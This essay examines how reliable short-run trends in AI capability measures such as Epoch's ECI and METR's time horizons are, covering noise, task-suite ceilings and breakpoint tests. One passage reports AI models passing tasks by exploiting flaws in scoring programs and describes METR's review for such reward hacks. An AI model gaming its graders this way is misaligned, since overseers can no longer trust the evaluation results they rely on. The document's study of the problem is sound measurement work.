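# How reliable are short-run trends in AI capability data as a basis for decisions?

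## What it means to detect a trend, to predict from it and to act on it

Short-run trends in AI capability data are lines that forecasters fit to AI models' test scores over a short window, usually three months to two years, to estimate how fast AI is improving. Few developers release models that can compete for the top score, so a window of that length may contain only a dozen relevant data points. Laboratories and governments still rely on these lines when they set safety thresholds and timetables, and investors watch them too.

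A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) merges many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one score per model. Working from data of 1 September, Epoch AI, a research institute, fitted a straight line through the record-setting models since September 2024 and found that the top score was rising by 14 points a year. By 9 November the line reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174: if the trend holds, the next record-setting model should land in that range nine times out of ten. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on that day, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave its score as 174. That is six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the old pace, and right at the edge of the interval. (Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results come in, so the comparison is a little rough.)

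Detecting a trend, predicting from it and acting on it are different tasks, and evidence good enough for one can be useless for another. In the spring Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, tried to detect a change of pace from a single quarter of data. He had to work with two versions of the index, Epoch's and Anthropic's, which differed for reasons nobody could fully explain to him. In June AGI Friday, in *The Fabled Fable 5*, called an earlier model "a bit above-trend" and predicted that the trends would roughly hold. In November Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, addressed what a company should do. He objected to Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed a safety threshold for speeding up AI research, citing an outside estimate that AI was already accelerating research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

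### The two main series

The older of the two series in these arguments comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

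Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, from picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds) to making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours). Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the geometric mean of the successful times became a task's length. For 21 tasks without such timings the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

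p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a task as long as the model's time horizon has a predicted success rate of 50%. With a time horizon of two hours, a β of 0.6 and logarithms to base 2, the predicted success rate is 23% for an eight-hour task, which is two doublings above the time horizon, and 77% for a half-hour task. It reaches 80% for a task of about 24 minutes. The value 0.6 is illustrative, but it is consistent with the finding of Kwa and colleagues that 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

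A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, who needs longer than someone who knows the code.

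The ECI needs no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a large α, which means scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability. Mixing easy and hard questions makes α smaller. C, D and α can't be observed directly, so a fitting program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. This is useful because models master most benchmarks within months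 or a few years, after which the scores no longer separate good models from better ones.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a constant while dividing α by it. Epoch therefore fixes the public scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5.2 landed six points above the line, a little under a third of the distance between those two models. The method also treats capability as a single number, though Ho and colleagues concede that it is not one. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, so the mix of benchmarks can affect which models come out ahead. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the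 AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### From scores to a line

Forecasters usually fit the trend line only to the frontier series, the models that each set a new record on release. Epoch's line since September 2024 runs through 13 models, from o1-mini at 137 to Claude Fable 5 at 162, although Epoch scored more than a hundred models from the same period. Claude Opus 4.5, at 150, would have set a record in the summer of 2025, but it came out in November, six days after Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153, so it doesn't affect the line. A frontier series can only go up, because a model enters it by beating the last record. The useful information is therefore how steeply the line rises and whether its slope changes.

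Time horizons have to be plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, because on an ordinary one the early models would all lie flat along the bottom. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. If a quantity starts at h₀ and grows exponentially with doubling time T, its value after time x is h₀ × 2^(x/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ h₀ + x/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. Equal steps up the axis multiply the time horizon by equal factors, and the growth from two seconds to 110 minutes is between eleven and twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

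Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models in both fits. Time horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sevenfold at the second.

The ECI's capability score, C, already behaves like a logarithm, so there is no need to take one before plotting it. A straight line on a chart of the ECI can therefore describe the same progress as an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon grows roughly as e^(3.69C), so equal additions to C multiply the time horizon by equal factors. The relation is fairly close, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. They also found that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, which by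 this formula means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

### Three standards for a trend

A trend, or a change in one, is *detectable* if a stated test can distinguish it from noise. On a frontier series, it is easy to reject the hypothesis of no trend, for the reason just given, but harder to reject the hypothesis that the trend has not changed. When Kwa and colleagues tested o3 against their long-run trend line, they found it above the line with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that if the old trend still held, a model would land that far from the line only about six times in a thousand. They concluded that progress in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster. One high point can come from a single good model as well as from faster progress overall. Using more models, Epoch AI later estimated that growth in the top ECI score had sped up by 90% at a breakpoint (a date at which the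 slope of the fitted line may change) in April 2024, and that growth in METR's series had sped up by 40% in October 2024.

A forecast is *skilful* if it beats a simple baseline on data that the forecaster did not use. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data held back from the fit. The comparison gave strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Epoch's September line can be tested on a smaller scale, against the simple baseline that the record would stay at 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two models shared the top score of 169 by 23 October. The line had reached 167 by then, so it missed by about two points, while the baseline missed by more than six. The line was therefore skilful, but only in a single trial with a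 lead time of under two months.

A trend can be clear in the data and still give a poor forecast. Epoch also fitted a line to ten record-setting models that were not reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer). Their scores climbed steadily, at about 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Extending that line to June 2026 as a forecast for AI in general gives a top score of about 144, but the actual top score was 162. The line described the ten models well enough, but the forecast was too low because developers had found another way to build models.

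A trend meets the last standard, *actionable*, if knowing it changes the user's decision for the better. Suppose that an evaluator's tasks measure time horizons reliably up to 16 hours, the limit that METR states for its own tasks, and that the best model has a time horizon of four hours. That model is two doublings below the limit, which would take nearly 14 months at 207 days per doubling or less than nine months at 131 days. If the evaluator needs a year to write harder tasks and time people on them, it has to start at once under the faster estimate but has a few weeks to spare under the slower one. If it needs only six months, it can wait under either estimate, so the dispute over the slope doesn't affect what it should do today.

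Even a skilful forecast may not help with a decision if it predicts the wrong quantity. Epoch's trend line predicts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but an employer wants to know whether a model can do the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for its employees. Even with a perfect forecast of those scores, Epoch's managers would not have known whether to hire.

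People use these trends to make very different decisions. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and Anthropic checks its AECI for a change of slope. METR's founders wanted policymakers and the public to be able to follow the pace of progress. In a 2026 profile of METR, The Indian Express described Wall Street studying METR's chart for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration, while AI companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers in the hope that the curve would keep rising. The same article quotes the researcher Nathan Witkin, who thinks the method is "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". An investor who agrees with him can ignore the chart, but a laboratory that doubts its measurements still has to decide whether to release its next model.

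People may have to make that decision before any test gives a clear answer, and it can still be sound. A significance test limits how often people raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. It does not give the probability that something has changed or account for the harm of missing a change. A safeguard is worth having when the probability of the loss it would prevent is greater than the safeguard's cost divided by the size of that loss. If it costs one twentieth of the loss, the probability needs to be above 5%. When the reporter asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. At a threshold of 5%, a researcher who answered 10% should want the safeguard and one who answered less than 1% should not, and neither needs a detected acceleration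 to decide.

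## How reliable the individual data points are

A trend line needs one number per model, but METR's measurements are ranges, and the ranges have widened as models have improved. In late 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave that interval as a reason not to take the 12 hours literally. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

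METR gets these intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data and fitting the curve to each draw. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A wide interval therefore means the estimate depends heavily on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

| Model | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
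| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 1.1 | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

The first four rows predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is almost 16 months of progress, although the model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

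An error in the newest point distorts a short trend line more than a long one. If the true doubling time is 131 days and a measurement error doubles the newest model's measured time horizon, an ordinary least-squares line through five models released three months apart gives a doubling time of 102 days. With 13 models over three years, the same error gives 125 days. An error of that size would not be surprising, because the top of the interval for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is more than three times the estimate.

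Some of the error cancels when models are compared. Models attempt mostly the same tasks, so an unusually easy set makes all of them look more capable, and the METR author considers comparisons between models a bit more certain than the individual figures. The cancellation makes the slope more reliable, but it helps much less with the several errors that affect mainly the newest models.

### The ceiling

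To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. The version 1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR can still rule out a low time horizon but can barely distinguish a high one from a very high one. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Joel Becker of METR says that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight hours or to 20.

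Because there is so little data beyond the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, the position of that point depends on the assumed shape of the curve and even on results from very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when the data were altered so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and moved the crossing point to a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

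The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6. When the analyst removed the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the analyst thought the scores were legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems generally. So even without an error, the choice of tasks can change the estimate by 40%.

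On 8 May, METR said its measurements are not reliable above 16 hours. The same update added Mythos Preview, whose score caused a weekend of excitement on X, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version 1.1 chart as ending with that model. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to try it.

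METR published its next round of results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which they describe in the rest of the title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks raise the limit on what METR can measure, but if it has to estimate their lengths instead of timing people, it replaces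 one source of error with another.

### Errors that more runs would not remove

Version 1.1 already relied on estimates of task length. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the whole suite lacked usable timings. METR's analyst checked the estimates on tasks that also had timings, and found that 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. The equivalent factor for a single timed attempt was three.

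These errors inflate results at the top of the scale, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed. To gauge the effect, the analyst added more noise to the lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though the analyst could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The estimates for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

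This could decide whether progress seemed to speed up in early 2026. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. At 131 days per doubling, a model released two and a half months later should reach seven or eight. Twelve hours looks like a sharp acceleration, and 7 hours 38 minutes looks like the old trend. (Adjusting Opus 4.5 for noise as well might lower the expected figure somewhat.)

Other corrections have the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed human attempts into account as well as successful ones, which raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic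 chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length does tilt the line. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Tom Cunningham, at METR, notes that most long tasks have no human timings, so a consistent misjudgment of their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the timings altogether because they come from what he considers a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. On the evidence so far, his objection has more force against any single time horizon than against the long-run slope. Its force against a line through the last few models is somewhere in between, because those are the models whose scores depend on the long tasks.

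METR's change of task suite made its trend line steeper. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 34. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the logarithms of the old and new time horizons for seven models and fits a line with a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite changed every model's time horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, most of the way to METR's new figure of 131.

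Although the models had not changed, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, presented the faster estimates of progress as the release's most important news. The estimated doubling time for models since 2024 had fallen from 109 days to 89. The new tasks may well be the better measure, as METR believes, in which case the old rate was too slow. But the revision does not show that progress had recently sped up. Costa's slope is also uncertain, because with seven models the comparison can reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. He calculates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models.

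In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own analysis. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves, a common technique called regularization, which made all the curves slightly too flat and exaggerated the time horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. It is barely visible on a chart that runs from seconds to hours, but it matters when comparing two models released ten weeks apart.

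Models can also pass a task without doing it, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for these reward hacks with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspect runs and decide the scores. METR also revised or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on. A hack that the reviewers miss counts as a success, and because there are only 31 long tasks, a few missed hacks would be enough to change the newest model's estimate. Better models are probably also better at finding such flaws, so the error may grow over time.

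Two series can also err together, so the speed-ups that Epoch found in the ECI and in METR's series in 2024 may not be independent confirmation of each other. Reasoning models arrived at that time, while benchmark developers were releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Tests that suit the new models can steepen the ECI beyond any general improvement. The mix of tasks in METR's suite could also exaggerate a speed-up, because 66 of the 228 tasks are very short single actions and the others mostly need many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes them 60% of the time. The same improvement adds five percentage points on single-step tasks and 25 on ten-step ones, so steady progress could look like acceleration as models move from the first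 kind to the second. There is some evidence against this, because METR's analyst found that dropping the short tasks changed time horizons by less than 10%. But that check only covered models from GPT-4 onwards, and earlier ones could do little except the short tasks.

### Which models get a point

Even if every score were exact, the trend would still depend on which models had been scored. Record scores also partly reflect luck. If three models are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with the same standard deviation, the best of the three scores will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the errors stay the same size over time, this raises the whole trend line. If they grow, as METR's have near the top of the range its tests can measure, the newest records are overstated the most and the line becomes steeper.

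Developers also choose when to release a model. Holding one back for four months moves its point four months to the right, almost a full doubling below the trend line if capability doubles every 131 days. Splitting the same progress into several small releases gives a smoother series with more points. METR also chooses which models to measure. It has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon. It had measured 33 models on its old suite but re-estimated only 14 of them on the new one, partly because some were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier.

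The most capable models may be missing from the data because they are not public. METR's investigators at Anthropic found three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's own index from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, an adjustment that forecasters outside the company can't normally make.

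Costa set out to forecast milestones in AI capability but ended up auditing the evidence. His record, which stops at 12 August 2026, covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events from 27 sources. He had hoped to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in his sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR time horizon. The gaps depend on what developers tend to disclose, so a forecaster cannot treat them as random.

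The evidence also comes mostly from one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results (73%). Costa adds up the squares of the sources' shares, a standard measure of concentration, and gets 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equal sources, although 16 contributed.

Costa's record counts 52 METR results, which probably overstates how much METR has measured. These results cover 26 systems, each at two success rates, 50% and 80%. Both figures for a system come from one fitted curve, and the METR author says they are not fully independent. Counting each system once would leave METR with 26 of 45 results, or 58%. Costa stresses that he selected the systems and that the percentages describe only his sample. He doesn't blame METR, whose documentation made the audit possible. The practical problem is that hardly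 anyone else runs a comparable long-term series that could expose errors specific to METR's.

### What a unit of progress is worth

Critics of these charts make the more basic objection that capability scores, even if exact, are ordinal, meaning they can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. If points on a capability scale aren't equal in this way, "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning.

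If the top score is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, the second gain is twice the first. Other scales can rank the models in the same order but show a different trend. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score gives 0, 1 and 2, which is steady progress. Replacing each original score s with 2^s gives 2, 4 and 16, so the second gain is six times the first.

The ECI's equation fixes the size of the steps, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, apart from shifts and stretches. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of its own shape, any change to the models' ECI values that kept their order would fit the benchmark scores equally well, so the spacing would no longer be fixed. Benchmark makers also aim their tests at current and near-future models, so the tests change as the models do.

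Time horizons do have a real unit, hours of human work, and a real zero, but it is unclear how much capability an hour represents. Measured in hours, the increase from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that as a description of what happened. A logarithmic scale gives a more believable picture, but then the scale is being chosen because its results seem believable. The critics suspect that the exponential growth partly reflects how people work, because the time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder.

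Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated this relationship from METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's. So models that climbed from a few minutes to half an hour may have improved less than the doublings in their time horizons suggest, and those doublings are not comparable with later ones.

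One reply to the critics is that people have learned to measure and predict in complex fields before. Another is that the exponential pattern does not depend on METR's particular curve. The alternative curves that METR's analyst tried on Opus 4.6 gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the 3,300-fold growth from GPT-2 to o3. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that one doubling is worth as much as another.

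Some forecasts can be tested without knowing how much capability a point represents. One example is a prediction that the top ECI score will reach 168 by a certain date, provided that Epoch keeps the scale stable. Another is a prediction that a model will solve half of a given set of week-long tasks. But a claim that capability itself is improving twice as fast as before also requires a reason to prefer one scale to the others, and there is no agreed reason for doing so.

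## Testing whether progress has changed pace

After choosing a scale, such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, a forecaster can test for a change of pace by fitting the same data with a straight line and with a line that bends once. The bent line always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

### Fitting a line with a bend

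The equation of the bent line is

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

where y is the score, t is time and τ is the breakpoint. Up to τ the last term is zero and the line has slope b. After τ it has slope b + c. The two pieces meet at the breakpoint, and the acceleration ratio is (b + c)/b. If the pace never changed, c is zero.

For a given date τ, ordinary least squares finds the values of a, b and c that give the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Usually nobody knows the date, so a program tries many and keeps the one with the smallest RSS. In December 2025 Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates this way, leaving out dates near the beginning and end of its data, where one side of the bend would have had very few points.

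One way to compare the two lines is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for every number it has to estimate:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of estimated parameters, and a lower BIC is better. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2.8 to the BIC. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, c and τ, so it has the lower BIC only if it reduces the RSS by at least 28%.

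The other common method is an F test, which gives the probability of so large an improvement if the pace had never changed. With the date fixed in advance,

F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (RSS₂/(n − 3))

where RSS₁ belongs to the straight line and RSS₂ to the bent one. This F is the square of the t-statistic for c, which is the estimate of c divided by its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. With 15 to 20 points, a t-statistic beyond about 2.1 in either direction would come up less than 5% of the time by chance.

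### Nine models a year

Suppose that nine frontier models come out evenly spaced over 12 months, that the time horizon doubles every four months, and that each measurement typically misses the trend by 0.5 doublings, or a factor of 1.4. This amount of noise is realistic, since it corresponds to a 95% interval whose top is about four times its bottom, much like METR's interval for GPT-5.

The slope is 0.25 doublings a month. Its standard error is the noise divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the release dates from their average. With releases every 1.5 months from 0 to 12, that sum is 135, so the standard error is 0.5/√135, or 0.043. The t-statistic is 0.25/0.043, or about 5.8. The time horizon is clearly growing, and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from three months to six.

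We can now add an earlier window of the same length, also with nine models, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. (Kwa and colleagues thought that roughly this change, from seven months to four, might have happened in 2024.) The earlier slope is 0.143, so the slope has risen by 0.107. Each slope has a standard error of 0.043, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.043² + 0.043²), or 0.061. The t-statistic is therefore only 1.8, below the 2.1 required, so the test can't confirm the change even though the pace has gone up by 75%. Making the two lines meet gives the same result here, because the break falls exactly in the middle.

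If the pace really had changed by this much, the test would notice only about 40% of the time. The remedy is a longer window, which helps in two ways, by adding models and by spreading them further apart:

| Length of each window | Models in each | Standard error of the change in slope | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 0.149 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 9 | 0.061 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 13 | 0.035 | 3.1 |
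| 24 months | 17 | 0.023 | 4.6 |

### The price of searching for the date

These figures assume that someone chose the date of the change before looking at the data. Trying every date and reporting the best one gives many chances to mistake noise for a change, so the largest t-statistic must exceed a higher threshold. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated thresholds for these tests, called sup-F tests because they use the largest F over all the candidate dates. For a single coefficient, the threshold for F is more than twice the ordinary one.

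Climate scientists have dealt with the same problem. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for a change in the rate of warming in the 54 annual temperatures from 1970 to 2023. If they had fixed the date of the change in advance, a t-statistic of 2.007 would have been enough to detect it. Because they searched for the date, they set the threshold by simulating 100,000 series with no change and recording the largest t-statistic in each. This raised the threshold to 3.108, equivalent to raising the F threshold from 4.0 to 9.7.

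If the errors of the 18 models in the worked example are independent, the threshold for them is also about 3. The t-statistic of 1.8 is then much too small, and even two windows of 18 months would only just be long enough. BIC has a lower threshold. With 17 evenly spaced points, it selects the bent line whenever the best t-statistic is above about 2.35, which happens by chance roughly one time in six.

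Correlation between neighbouring errors also causes false alarms. Successive models from one developer often share a base model and its particular strengths, so if one scores above the trend, the next probably will too. A run of high scores then looks like a change of slope. In a long series, a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring errors makes the true standard error about 36% larger than the ordinary least squares estimate. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately ignored this correlation and also let the line jump at each break, they found changes in 2000 and 2012 that disappeared in the better model.

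Forecasters can also choose among many series, including the ECI or the AECI, time horizons for 50% or 80% success, and record-setting models or all models. If someone tests four independent series at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%, and with ten it is 40%. The real series overlap, so the chance is lower than these figures but still above 5%. Repeating the test after every release raises it again.

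### Undetected does not mean absent

The temperature record shows how large a change can go undetected. The rate of warming rose 53% after 2012, from 0.019 °C to 0.029 °C a year, with a t-statistic of 1.53. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that the rate would have had to rise by 107% to pass the test, and acknowledged that a smaller increase could be real but undetected. They estimated that a surge beginning in 2010 would have to be an 84% rise for the test to detect it in 2024, but only 39% by 2040.

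Removing known sources of noise made a change in pace detectable sooner. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports that Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun and subtracted them from five temperature records. They then found an acceleration in every record with more than 98% confidence, while the same tests on the unadjusted data did not reach 95%. However, Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, points out that the tests leave out the uncertainty in the subtraction itself. Beaulieu welcomed the result but warned that the acceleration may prove temporary.

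AI forecasters could try the same approach. Some of the scatter around a capability trend has known causes, such as a change of task suite or an unusual set of benchmarks for one model, and removing that scatter would reveal a change of pace earlier. They would have to be careful, because a correction can also create or remove a bend in the trend. Correcting for noisy task lengths, for example, could do this with Opus 4.6.

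### Epoch's detection study

Ho and colleagues were much more optimistic about how soon a change shows up. They simulated 30 benchmarks that become steadily harder and models whose capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. They tested each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models, without fixing the date of the bend in advance. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

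When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

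The researchers also simulated histories in which the pace of progress did not change. The method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. In its summary for general readers, Epoch AI wrote that the method can "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" and did not mention the false alarms. The paper is more cautious and recommends the method as a way to flag possible accelerations for further study.

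With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm can multiply the odds of an acceleration by at most 2.6, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. An alarm would therefore raise a 10% chance of an acceleration to at most about 22%.

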